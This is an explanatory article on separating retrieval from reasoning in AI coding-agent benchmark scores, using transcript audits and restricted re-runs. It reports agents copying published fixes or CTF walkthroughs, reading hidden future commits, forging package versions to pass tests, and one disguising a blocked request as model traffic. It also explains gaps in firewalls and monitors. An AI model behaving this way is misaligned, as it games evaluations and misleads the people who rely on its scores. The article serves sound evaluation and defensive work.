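# Measuring retrieval and reasoning in AI agents' benchmark scores with restricted re-runs

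## What a networked agent's score combines

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to read files and run commands, and choosing each step after seeing the results of the last. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, working environment and instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, which developers use to compare agents and track progress from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, a grader as the logic that marks the attempt, and a transcript as the complete record of what the agent did. The score that leaderboards usually publish is the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent passes.

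A score depends on both the model and the harness. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT models scored higher on Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, than on Terminus-2, a bare command-line harness, with gaps from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. Scores also vary because a model's output differs between runs, so the same agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next.

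The best-known tests of coding agents belong to the SWE-bench family. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how their tasks are built. The builders take a bug report (an "issue") that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved on the code-hosting site GitHub, and pair it with the pull request, the code change that the developers merged to fix the bug. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and others should pass both before and after the fix. The agent passes the task only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks from twelve Python projects. According to Epoch AI, its builders kept only merged pull requests that had also changed the project's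 own tests. The tasks of its intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, also come from the change history of repositories (a project's stored code and its history), some of them private, according to OpenAI.

So each of these problems had been solved before it became a test, and the solutions from the public projects are on the web.

### Three routes to a pass

In an invented example, an open-source library converts written durations into seconds. A user complains that it converts "1h30" to 3,600 seconds instead of 5,400. The maintainers find that the parser ignores a trailing number with no unit, and in March they merge a fix that reads such a number as minutes. A benchmark builder later gives an agent the February version of the code and the user's complaint.

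The agent can derive the fix. It runs the parser on "1h30", gets the wrong number, reads the function to find where it drops the last two digits, and edits the code.

The agent can also recall the fix. If the library is popular, the model's training data may well have included the April version, and the model can then write the corrected function largely from memory, perhaps before opening the file.

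The agent can instead look up the fix. It fetches the merged pull request from GitHub, or installs the library's newest release and opens the same file, and copies the fix from there.

The grader checks only the final code. All three routes can produce the same few lines and pass, and the pass rate counts them together. People who read "80% of bugs fixed" as a forecast of how the agent will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet are assuming that most of the passes came from the first route.

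In real runs, these routes mix. An agent may locate the faulty line by itself and then fetch the merged fix to check its idea. Partial memory can also guide a search. On one task from the web framework Django, OpenAI found GPT-5.2 reasoning that a parameter had "maybe" been added around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description did not specify it. The model acted on what it remembered, but an agent with open network access could also use such a memory as a good search query.

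Answer retrieval here means only the third route, finding the task's own published solution during the run. Reading the manual for Python's regular expressions while repairing the duration parser is ordinary lookup, and so is reading the source code of another library the parser depends on. An agent can use the same tool for both lookup and answer retrieval. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, left the internet open in its SWE-bench runs so that agents could install the packages a task needed. OpenAI's o3 used the package installer to download the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and read the fix there.

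Some cases stay unclear even with the full transcript. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe one from Poolside, a company that trains coding models. While working on a problem about path tracing, a method of rendering images, Poolside's agent found a well-known small path tracer on its author's website. The program resembled the task but was not its solution. Good engineers do much of their work by mapping new problems to similar solved ones, and Adams and colleagues decline to dismiss the search as cheating. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) defines three levels of exposure for agents that answer questions by searching the web: search results that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that reveal context about the question, and pages that contain both the question and its correct answer.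 Only the third is strictly answer retrieval, though the first two can steer an agent towards it.

### Why new tasks are still exposed

The second and third routes are easy to confuse because in both the agent benefits from a solution that somebody else wrote. The older concern is training contamination, where test material ends up in the model's training data. OpenAI found solid evidence of this when it had GPT-5 probe three other models for memorized material from SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

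Answer retrieval happens during the test, after any training contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes the two by direction, with the data reaching the model in training contamination and the model reaching the data in retrieval. Training contamination depends on a benchmark and a body of training data, so in principle it could be assessed once. Retrieval depends on one run of one model in one harness, with whatever access that run allowed, so benchmark developers can't certify in advance that no agent will look up the answers.

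Using fresh tasks is the standard defence against memorisation, but it does not stop an agent from retrieving the solution. Suppose that the model's training data stops in January, the maintainers merge the duration fix in March, the builder turns it into a task in May, and the agent runs in June. The model cannot have memorised the fix, but the agent can still download it. The solution has to be public before training ends for the model to recall it, but only before the run for the agent to retrieve it. When a task is made from an already solved public problem, its answer is public before the task is written. CAISI notes that evaluation-time leaks in general can occur even when the benchmark's data postdates the model's release.

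This also happens outside software repositories. Cybench is a set of tasks from past hacking competitions in which the agent must find a secret string, the "flag". Competitors often publish walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI found GPT-5 downloading such a walkthrough with an ordinary command-line tool, searching the text for the flag's format, and submitting what it found. In another case, agents didn't need the network, because they came across a Cybench solution string in a configuration file that someone had left readable inside the task's environment.

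### The restricted re-run and its two questions

An evaluator can try to separate the routes combined in a pass rate by removing one of them. The procedure starts from an open run, in which the agent can reach the network, the repository's later history, or both. The evaluator then does a restricted re-run, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with some or all sources of the answer removed. The model, harness, instructions and grader should stay the same, so that access is the only deliberate change. A lost solve is a task that the agent passed in the open run but failed in the restricted one. The point drop is the open score minus the restricted score, in percentage points.

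People bring two questions to such an experiment. The first is how many of the passing solutions the agent retrieved, which the transcripts of the open run can show. The second is how many tasks the agent passed but would have failed without retrieval. Answering that requires the re-run, because the transcripts only record what happened when retrieval was available.

The share of passes in which an agent retrieved the answer can be much larger than the drop in its score when retrieval is restricted. In a hypothetical example, an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks in the open run, and its transcripts show that it fetched the published fix in 50 of those 80, or 62.5%. In the restricted re-run it passes 70, a drop of only 10 points. If the restriction removed only the fixes and luck played no part, the agent could have solved about 40 of those 50 tasks another way but copied the answer anyway, which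 is plausible when copying takes a single command. Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports a similar result in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro solutions, yet its score fell by 14.1 points without access.

Quoting the 63% as the inflated part of the score confuses the two questions, and it is equally wrong to infer from a small drop that the agent rarely copied.

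A drop in score without network access can overstate how much an agent relies on retrieving fixes. Cutting the network also removes manuals and package downloads, so an agent may fail a task even if it never retrieved the answer when it had access. A pass without the network doesn't establish that the agent derived the fix, because it may have recalled it from memory.

### When retrieval is a fault

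Looking things up is not wrong in itself. Writing for CAISI in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. NIST's *Background* states explicitly that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that a solution was off limits. Similarly, Angulo and colleagues count prior access to an answer as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the claimed capability.

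For the duration bug, the claim is presumably that the agent can repair faults nobody has repaired yet. A programmer facing a live bug can read manuals and search forums but cannot open a fix that hasn't been written, so an agent that opens the fix is no longer in the situation the test imitates. If the claim were instead that the agent can carry a known fix back into an older release, finding the merged pull request would be the competent first step.

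Many tests are designed to let agents search. *BeyondSWE* (2026) notes that Codex and Claude Code, two widely used coding harnesses, increasingly offer web search as a normal part of the work, and its benchmark deliberately includes tasks that require knowledge from outside the repository. Evaluators can't always disable network access, even when they want to. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, requires the agent to download a video of somebody playing the text adventure *Zork* and extract the moves. The agent needs network access to get the video, but it can use the same access to look up the moves. Adams and colleagues point to a run in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the list of commands.

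Loopholes can also be unfair to some models. A model that follows the spirit of the instructions scores below an equally able one that exploits a loophole, and NIST counts this among the ways loopholes harm comparisons between models.

### From discovery to paired runs

Retrieval became a prominent problem for coding benchmarks in 2025, when users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading later versions of the projects they were repairing. The version-control system git stores every saved state of a project, called a commit. Restoring an earlier commit changes the files the agent sees, but the later commits stay in a hidden directory unless somebody deletes them. The containers, the packaged environments in which agents attempt the tasks, still held later commits. An agent could list them all with one command, search the list for words from the bug report, and print the fix.

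It is unclear how much this inflated scores in 2025. When CAISI searched its own logs that autumn, it found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at future commits in some runs, but found no case where the model had viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on. The maintainers removed the future commits from the containers, but Jain notes that Cursor's copies predated this change. In May 2026, Adams and colleagues found the same leak in SWE-Bench Pro and other benchmarks, after the score of a model in training rose by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend.

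In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) report that search agents found benchmark questions with their answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, the agents' accuracy on those questions fell.

In 2026 evaluators of coding agents began to publish paired runs of several models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on the same 300 tasks before and after removing later commits. None scored higher afterwards, and the largest fall was 8.0 points. Chance would normally push a few of the eight scores up, so the lack of any increase is some evidence of a real effect, even for models whose scores fell only slightly. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of code for video games, tested five configurations with the network open and with it sealed. The four that retrieved the original projects' source code all scored higher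 with the network open.

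## Evidence from transcripts: how often agents fetch the answer

The transcripts of an open run show what the agent looked at before it passed, so an evaluator can count retrieved answers without running anything again. A transcript audit sorts these transcripts by whether the agent fetched the answer. Evaluators usually use software for most of the reading because there is so much text. The UK's AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts in its evaluations, each dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

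### Deciding what counts

An agent that passes by fetching the fix searches for it, sees it in a tool's output, edits the code, and then passes the tests. But in the duration-parser example, an agent could also search the project's pull requests and find nothing, or open the merged fix after writing the same lines itself. So an auditor who counts searches will get a higher figure from the same transcripts than one who counts only passes that depended on a fetched fix.

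Published audits count answer lookup differently. CAISI's figures include only cases where the lookup led to a successful solution. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) counts every trial in which the agent fetched the fix, whether or not it went on to pass. The paper mainly compares three coding harnesses across seven models, and its audit covers early runs in which agents could reach the web.

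The rule must also exclude ordinary lookup. CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that agents in its evaluations used the internet mostly to install software packages, and on the hacking tasks also to consult documentation. A package install should count only when the package is the library under repair and the agent then reads its source.

### Pattern searches and model reviewers

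Liu and Han ran a pattern search on the text that agents passed to their tools, looking for signs that an agent had retrieved the original project's fix: a hit in a GitHub search, a commit's patch, the changes in a pull request, or the repaired file itself. This kind of search is easy to run and repeat, and it doesn't depend on whether the trial passed. But it finds only the routes its designer thought of. For example, Liu and Han's list doesn't include installing a newer release through the package manager, which o3 did in CAISI's runs.

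CAISI had language models read the transcripts instead. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the task's score, the intended solution, and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. For each detection, a reviewer returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find the evidence quickly. CAISI averages the confidences and reports detections with an average of at least 5. For example, confidences of 8, 6 and 2 average 5.3, so the detection would be reported.

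CAISI deliberately made its reviewers over-sensitive at first, such as by having them report any internet search, then tightened the rubric after reading the reported cases by hand. Where the reviewers disagreed, the rule was often unclear. The reviewers also raised false alarms on hacking tasks, where the flag can be hidden in many legitimate places, until CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

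CAISI told the reviewers whether the agent had passed because they had trouble working this out from the transcript. This makes sense when the aim is to find shortcuts that succeeded, but it can bias a comparison of pass rates. A reviewer who knows that a trial passed may look harder for a suspicious download, which would make retrieval seem more closely linked to success than it is. gmagazine reports that Cursor's auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing the results. Evaluators who need both kinds of information can have reviewers classify the transcripts blind and add the results afterwards.

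Human checks usually cover only one kind of error. CAISI's staff validated every successful case they reported, which removes false alarms but not misses, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases. Estimating the misses requires reading a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag. If a reader finds no retrieval in 100 of these, the true rate among unflagged transcripts could still be about 3%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is about 15 trials. Liu and Han mention no human check in the appendix that describes their scan.

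### CAISI's counts

CAISI searched logs that it had collected for other purposes, from models released in 2024 and 2025. On the 40 Cybench tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 had. It found none for Claude Opus 4, three versions of Claude Sonnet, o4-mini, GPT-4o, two versions of DeepSeek's R1, or Alibaba's QwQ. The number of attempts per task varied between models, so these counts can't be compared as rates. At the time, CAISI's instructions didn't tell the agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs.

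The SWE-bench Verified logs covered 498 tasks with one attempt per model. In two attempts (0.4%), o3 built a successful solution after reading a newer version of the code. CAISI found no such case for GPT-5, Opus 4, o4-mini or R1-0528. Counting those two solutions as failures would lower o3's score by less than half a percentage point.

Unsuccessful shortcuts were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 also tried to make the tests load a newer installed copy of the library instead of the one it was repairing, which never worked. In one of the runs where Opus 4 looked at later commits, it searched for a string related to the bug's tests and found a commit that had changed their logic. CAISI did not count this as retrieving the fix, but an agent can still learn from such a commit what the hidden tests require.

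### The leakage audit of 2026

Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%) on SWE-bench Verified. In 152 of those 312 trials, the agent cited the number of the task's own issue or pull request, which is hard to explain as a search for general documentation. In 310 of them, the agent edited a file after the lookup, so very few agents can have fetched the fix only to check finished work. The Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 trials (under 1%).

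CAISI's 0.4% and Liu and Han's 71% come from audits of different models in different harnesses, and CAISI counted only successful uses of the newer code. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show growth over a year.

The difference between Claude and the other models may partly reflect how well each model follows instructions. After the audit, Liu and Han moved the offline condition "from the prompt to the network layer", which suggests that they had previously only told the agents to stay offline. Their appendix doesn't break the counts down by task or harness, so differences in set-up may also have contributed.

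### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve, which publishes the coding benchmark DeepSWE, audited runs on SWE-Bench Pro in which the containers still held the commit with the fix. Claude models used these stored fixes the most. Datacurve marked a run "cheated" if the agent had passed by reading the answer, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026).

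AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a conference talk about this work, gives frequencies of 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% on average for Gemini models, and zero for GPT models. It describes these as attempts to recover the fix from the history, and gives neither exact denominators nor separate figures for each benchmark. Opus 4.6 may therefore have looked for the answer in a quarter of some set of runs and sometimes found nothing, whereas VentureBeat's description would mean that it read the answer each time. The order of the model families is probably more reliable than the percentages.

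Datacurve's later *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) revises its own benchmark but not the SWE-Bench Pro figures. Datacurve now deletes later commits from the containers in which agents work on DeepSWE. To check whether the earlier version had leaked solutions, it searched the original projects, as of 5 June, for code resembling its tasks' solutions and found none. For the one source it covers, this check is stronger than a transcript audit because an agent can't have read a fix that the history never contained. It also doesn't require judging what the agent was trying to do.

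Claude comes last in Liu and Han's audit and first in Datacurve's. The model versions may well differ, and the fixes came from different places. Liu and Han looked for fixes fetched from the web, while the agents in Datacurve's audit had the fix on disk. An agent that rarely goes online for an answer may still read one in a project's history, which developers routinely check to see why code is the way it is. An evaluator therefore can't assume that either figure would hold for the same model family on another benchmark.

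### Why 96% against 71% is not the effect of retrieval

Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials that Liu and Han scored, those that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, and those that never used the network passed 71% of the time. (The share of trials that fetched the fix is also 71%, by coincidence.) The comparison leaves out trials that used the network without fetching the fix. The 25-point difference in pass rates does not necessarily measure how much retrieval helps.

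The 96% pass rate is unsurprising, since an agent that has the accepted fix should nearly always pass. We don't know how often those same trials would have passed without the fix. The 71% is not a reliable estimate of this, because it comes from other trials, in which the agent did not use the network, and agents do not make that choice at random.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, and fetching the fix has no effect on whether it passes. In 100 of the tasks the bug report points clearly to the faulty function, and the agent passes 95%. In the other 100 the report is vague, and it passes 55%. Clear reports make better search queries, so the agent finds the fix for 80 of the clear tasks but only 20 of the vague ones. It then passes 87 of the 100 tasks where it fetched the fix and 63 of the 100 where it didn't, a 24-point gap that comes entirely from the clarity of the reports.

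The comparison can also understate the effect of retrieval. Suppose a fetched fix raises the pass rate to 96% on any task, but the agent searches mainly when it is stuck, so it fetches fixes on 20 clear tasks and 80 vague ones. The trials with a fetched fix produce 96 passes and the others produce 87, a gap of 9 points. Without the fix, the first group would have produced 63 passes, so retrieval added 33 points.

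Differences of this size are realistic. In Liu and Han's later offline runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the Claude Code harness passed 11 of the 45 hardest tasks (24%) and 310 of the 445 others (70%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the same 45. The 96% and the 71% each pool several models, so they could differ partly because a stronger model fetched the fix more often, or because agents found fixes more often for easier bugs.

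*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's training runs. The model solved 60% of its tasks overall. Its solve rate was 72% in the 4% of runs where it retrieved what the team calls a solution artifact, 62% in the 7% where it looked up an external fix, and 57% in the 21% where it searched the repository's history.

Reading old commits is unlikely to make an agent worse at fixing bugs. The Qwen Team had already removed commits later than the original pull request, so the history should no longer have contained the fix. Agents probably search the history more when they are stuck. The same kind of selection could be raising or lowering the figures for the other two behaviours and for Liu and Han's trials.

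### Missed retrieval and unneeded retrieval

An audit can establish exposure, meaning that the answer was visible to the agent during the run, but a clean transcript is weaker evidence that the agent never saw it. If an agent writes and runs a script that downloads the fix, a scan that checks only the final command for web addresses will miss the download. Some harnesses also let the main agent delegate work to a second agent, whose actions may be recorded in a separate log.

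It is harder to tell whether the agent needed the answer. The order of events helps a little. If the agent opens the merged fix for the duration parser before looking at any code, the auditor learns almost nothing about whether it could have found the bug. If it had already written a working repair, the lookup was probably unnecessary. For many tasks the question may not have a yes-or-no answer, since Liu and Han found that repeating an unchanged run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hardest tasks.

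This limits what an evaluator can do with an audit. CAISI suggests discarding trials in which an agent broke the rules if such trials are rare, or having the scoring system mark them as failures if they are common. Both are reasonable ways to enforce a rule, but neither gives the score the agent would have had without retrieval. The earlier hypothetical agent passed 80 of 100 tasks, fetched the fix in 50 of those passes, and passed 70 tasks in the restricted re-run. Marking the 50 as failures gives a score of 30%, which assumes the agent would have solved none of them by itself. Discarding them leaves 30 passes in 50 trials, or 60%, which assumes it would have done as well on the discarded tasks as on the rest. The agent could actually solve about 40 of the 50, but an evaluator could not have learned this from the transcripts.

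## How to build the restricted run

Evaluators often close a benchmark's leaks in the same release that repairs its other faults, so an open run and a restricted run can easily differ in more than access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of SWE-Bench Pro that cut agents off from the network, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Some repairs turned failures into passes without any change in the agent's work. For example, the old grader could not apply its tests when the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed, which made 44 runs by two models fail. The repairs raise scores and the network restriction presumably lowers them, so the difference between a model's old score and its V2 score doesn't measure retrieval.

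### What stays the same

Both runs need the same version of the model. Providers can update a hosted model without changing its name, so it is safest to request a dated version and do the two runs close together. The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, should match too. In Cursor's paired runs, Jain found that the same model's score dropped by different amounts at different effort settings.

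The prompt affects how often an agent looks for the answer. Jain reports that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. An evaluator also has to decide whether to tell the restricted agent that it is offline. Telling it makes the two runs' prompts differ, but an agent that isn't told may waste time on requests that fail. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator reports it. A ban on searching doesn't belong in the open run, though. The standard prompt in *Claw-SWE-Bench* prohibits network access, which makes sense for a sealed benchmark, but an agent that obeyed it in an open run would produce a partly restricted score.

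Harnesses affect some models' scores more than others', so an evaluator can't change the harness and correct for it afterwards. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses each. GLM-5.3's scores stayed within about one point of each other, while Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. How the evaluator collects the finished work can matter even more. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, one model in one harness scored 19.3% when it had to write out its changes as a patch, and 71.2% when the benchmark's own software extracted them from the edited files. Most of the patches the model wrote were malformed and could not be applied.

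The same time limit can affect the two runs differently, because copying a fix may take a minute and deriving it an hour. A limit that no agent reaches in the open run can therefore cut off many attempts in the restricted one. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 of 642 runs, although 65 of those still passed with the code as it stood at the deadline. *Claw-SWE-Bench* allows 60 minutes and the Center for AI Safety 100, so the same agent could show different drops in score under the three limits. The evaluator should use one limit for both runs and count how many attempts reach it in each. If an agent solves a task in the open run but runs out of time in the restricted one, it may only have needed longer. Limits on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and on steps cause the same problem. Slower hardware has a similar effect,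 so the Center for AI Safety fixes the processors and memory for each task.

Each run also has to start from the same state, with nothing left over from earlier runs. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares coding agents with different tools on the same tasks. Its harness discards every file written under one condition before starting the next, because an ordinary git reset would leave some behind. It also gives each run a new configuration directory, so no session records carry over. Agents can get answers from leftover files. An audit of an early version of *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents update software documentation, found that 6% of runs had copied from other agents' earlier transcripts because the agents shared a machine.

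### Removing the project's later history

Evaluators usually isolate the history by replacing the repository with a new one that has a single commit, containing the files as they stood before the fix. The Center for AI Safety and Cursor both do this, and restore the original history when the tests run. The Center for AI Safety moves the original to a hidden location inside the container while the agent works. This is weaker than removing it from the container, since an agent that can run any command can in principle find any file there. The Center for AI Safety warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive.

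A partly cleaned set of containers is easy to mistake for a fully cleaned one. The containers that *Claw-SWE-Bench* reused from an earlier benchmark had no later commits for Python projects. For projects in other languages, the builders had only cut the link to the online repository, so the later commits were still stored in the containers. Some task descriptions mentioned pull request numbers, which agents could use to find the right commit.

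The fix may also be on disk outside the git history, such as in a newer installed copy of the library. For its SWE-bench Verified tasks, *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes hiding other installed copies of the package under repair, along with caches, stored credentials and stray patch files. The model then starts only if an automatic check confirms that the container has no route to the network. The study left the original git data in its SWE-Bench Pro containers, so a description of isolation on one benchmark may not apply to another, even within a single paper.

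If an evaluator removes the history and the network together, the drop in score combines the two effects. Jain describes Cursor's drops this way. *Claw-SWE-Bench* blocks the network as standard and compares scores before and after removing later commits, so its drops should reflect the history alone. To measure how much each source contributed, an evaluator has to run the agent with each one removed separately.

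### From a request to a sealed network

The weakest restriction is an instruction not to search. It requires no extra setup and leaves package downloads working, but differences in how far models' scores drop would then partly reflect how well each model follows instructions. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found no benchmark in its survey that blocked the network itself. SWE-bench left the choice of whether to block it to whoever supplied the harness, and two of the surveyed systems kept agents offline only by limiting the actions available to them.

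An evaluator can instead block particular sites. The Center for AI Safety's containers block five GitHub addresses at startup and leave the rest of the internet open, so an agent can still install packages and most other tools it might want. But the evaluator has to list every site that holds the fix, and public code spreads to mirrors, package registries and other people's copies. In Cursor's audit, one agent found both the hidden tests and the reference fix on a mirror of SWE-bench, which a list of code hosts might well have missed.

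Cursor's strict harness denies all network access by default, except through a proxy, a server that relays the agent's requests. The proxy accepts only requests to listed package registries (the services from which package managers download libraries), so it blocks even mirrors that nobody has heard of. But registries also distribute the repaired versions of libraries, and o3 found a fix this way in CAISI's runs. Jain calls the proxy a "best-effort control". To stop the agent from downloading the fix, the proxy would also have to refuse requests for the library under repair, or at least for any release later than the task's starting commit.

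Some tasks require access to registries. In each *VulnBump* task (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to upgrade a dependency that has a known security flaw, and it could make little progress without downloading newer versions.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 uses the strictest of these arrangements, which Dan and colleagues call the locked protocol. While the agent works, its container can reach only the model endpoint, the address where the provider serves the model. The network is open during setup, and again during grading because 32 of the tasks download packages when their tests run. The containers hold no commit with the fix. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to the model endpoint, and the network controls blocked it.

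Dan and colleagues also found that, without the lock, Claude Opus 5 contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%). In 25 of those runs, it downloaded the repository it was meant to be repairing. Under the lock, it failed only four of the 642 tasks. Even if all four were among those 25, it passed at least 21 of the 25 without the download, either by working out the fix or by remembering it. The 5% rate applies to one model in one harness. Another frontier model had copied the reference solution in 351 of its solved tasks before the team closed the network.

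### Search tools that run outside the container

A firewall around the container controls only traffic from the container. Many providers offer a web search that runs on their own servers and adds the results directly to the model's context. The firewall has to allow the harness's connection to the model endpoint because the agent can't work without the model, and it can't separate replies that include search results from other replies. Some harnesses also run their own web tools on the host machine, outside the container. In either case, the model could read the merged fix even if the container's network settings block access to it.

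The evaluator therefore has to switch these tools off in the harness or in the requests to the provider. Dan and colleagues disabled the web tools in Claude Code and the hosted search in Codex. A harness setting can fail silently after an update, so it is worth checking before the run that the agent can't search when asked to look up something harmless.

The restricted run still needs the firewall when the search tool is disabled, because an agent with a command line can download web pages if its container has a network connection.

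### Why grading belongs in a clean container

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran the hidden tests in the same container the agent had used, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the result, including programs and installed packages outside its solution. This matters especially in a restricted re-run because blocking network access gives agents a new reason to make such changes. In Dan and colleagues' runs, some agents that could not download a package built a fake one. Gemini did so in three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a package version. All of these attempts passed in the agent's own container and failed in a clean one.

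If the evaluator had kept the old grading, these false passes would have raised the restricted score and made the drop look smaller. The locked protocol instead saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the container, and runs the tests there. If the two containers give different results, the team grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean grades. An agent can still put an imitation library in the patch, so the team also inspects patches for signs of this.

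The restricted run must also keep the grader's tools out of the agent's reach. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents configure software for deployment, reports that an early version exposed the control interface for the grader's containers to the agent's processes. The team replaced the configuration after an isolation audit found the problem.

Both runs should use clean grading. If an evaluator adds it only to the restricted run, any drop in score from removing forged passes would be wrongly attributed to the loss of network access.

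### When the restriction removes too much

DoGBench has the most direct evidence on how often a sealed container removes something the task legitimately requires. Its tasks come from public projects, and each gives the agent a code change or a reported gap in the documentation. In a pilot with web access, 26 of 85 runs (30.6%) retrieved the original pull request and the documentation the maintainers had merged. With so few runs, the true rate could be about ten percentage points higher or lower, but it was clearly high enough to spoil the scores. Liu and colleagues therefore sealed the environment except for the connection to the model.

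They then reviewed 683 sealed transcripts from tasks on which no agent had produced documentation good enough to merge. In 73 of them (10.7%), the agent had made a network request that the seal blocked. In 63 of those 73, a correct answer didn't require the network, and the agents were mostly trying to install packages, build the documentation or run formatting checks. In the other 10 (1.5% of all the transcripts), the agent sought outside evidence that a correct patch required and the task had not supplied.

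Using failed tasks makes this a fairly demanding test, since missing information should be more common in them than in successes. But the count covers only needs that led to a request, and an agent that knows it is offline may never try to open a page it would have found useful. The 1.5% figure also comes from documentation tasks whose inputs already include the relevant code. It would probably be much higher on a benchmark like BeyondSWE, where some tasks can't be solved from the repository alone.

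In coding tasks the missing resource is more often a package. For example, 32 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 download packages during testing, so an agent working offline probably can't run those tests in full to check its own work. The best remedy is to install what the task needs in the container beforehand. To find out what is missing, the evaluator can run a pilot and, before starting, run the project's existing tests inside the sealed container. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes every task and that an empty patch fails every one. This is a good check on the grader, but it does not test what the agent can do while it works, because the network is open during grading.

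When the evaluator can't tell which resources matter, a third run with an intermediate restriction helps. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with open access, 72 with only the model endpoint and package registries, and 65 with only the model endpoint. Apart from chance variation, the drop from 72 to 65 comes from losing the registries. The agent may have lacked packages it needed, or it may have lost access to fixes it had been finding in newer releases. The transcripts of the intermediate run can help distinguish these explanations.

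### Checking that the restriction held

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, used a weaker restriction and then checked it thoroughly. They had agents write SAT solvers, programs that determine whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Each agent received 80% of the formulas in a family, taken from a public database, and wrote a solver specialised for that family. The researchers then measured the solver's speed on the remaining 20%. In pilot runs with internet access, the agents did well, but the researchers found it nearly impossible to stop them from finding information about the withheld formulas.

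Full isolation would have prevented this, but the researchers wanted agents to be able to install packages. So they disabled the search tool in Codex and told the agents not to use the internet. After the 567 runs, a script searched the agents' commands for network-related words, and a language model read the transcripts, using the script's matches as leads. The model also checked the source code of the agents' solvers for bundled copies of existing solvers. A stronger model then judged the flagged runs, and people reviewed every run it labelled as cheating and a sample of the unflagged runs.

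The transcript check and the code check each flagged four runs, with one run flagged by both. The researchers confirmed all seven as violations, reran them, and found no violations in the repeats. The violation rate of about 1% suggests that the request mostly worked, though only for one model in one harness. No agent had tried to install a package, so the reason for leaving the network open did not apply. Green and colleagues conclude that full isolation would have been more robust.

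Even when people review every flag, transcript checks of this kind can't exclude prior knowledge or recognition of a task, because, as *Agentic Distributional Regression* (2026) notes in its work on agents that write statistical programs, scans cover only visible text. A network log can also record a request that a script made without printing anything. *FDE-Bench* keeps its proxy's access log for every run for this reason, as one of its contamination controls. The log would not show a search that the provider ran on its own servers, so the tool settings still need to be checked.

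### What to report

A reader can interpret a drop only if the evaluator discloses:

- the exact model version, effort setting and harness version, and the full prompt for each run, including anything it tells the agent about network access;
- the list of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and any task that the evaluator repaired or dropped between the runs;
- the limits on time, tokens and steps, the hardware, and how many attempts reached a limit in each run;
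- what the evaluator did with the repository's history, caches and other installed copies of the code;
- which addresses the container could reach during setup, work and grading, and whether the network enforced the restriction or the prompt only asked for it;
- which web tools outside the container were available, and how the evaluator confirmed that the others were off;
- how the evaluator collected and graded the solutions, and whether grading took place in a fresh container;
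- how many requests the restriction blocked, and how many of these sought something the task legitimately needed;
- how the evaluator checked compliance, which runs it excluded or repeated, and whether it set the rule for this in advance;
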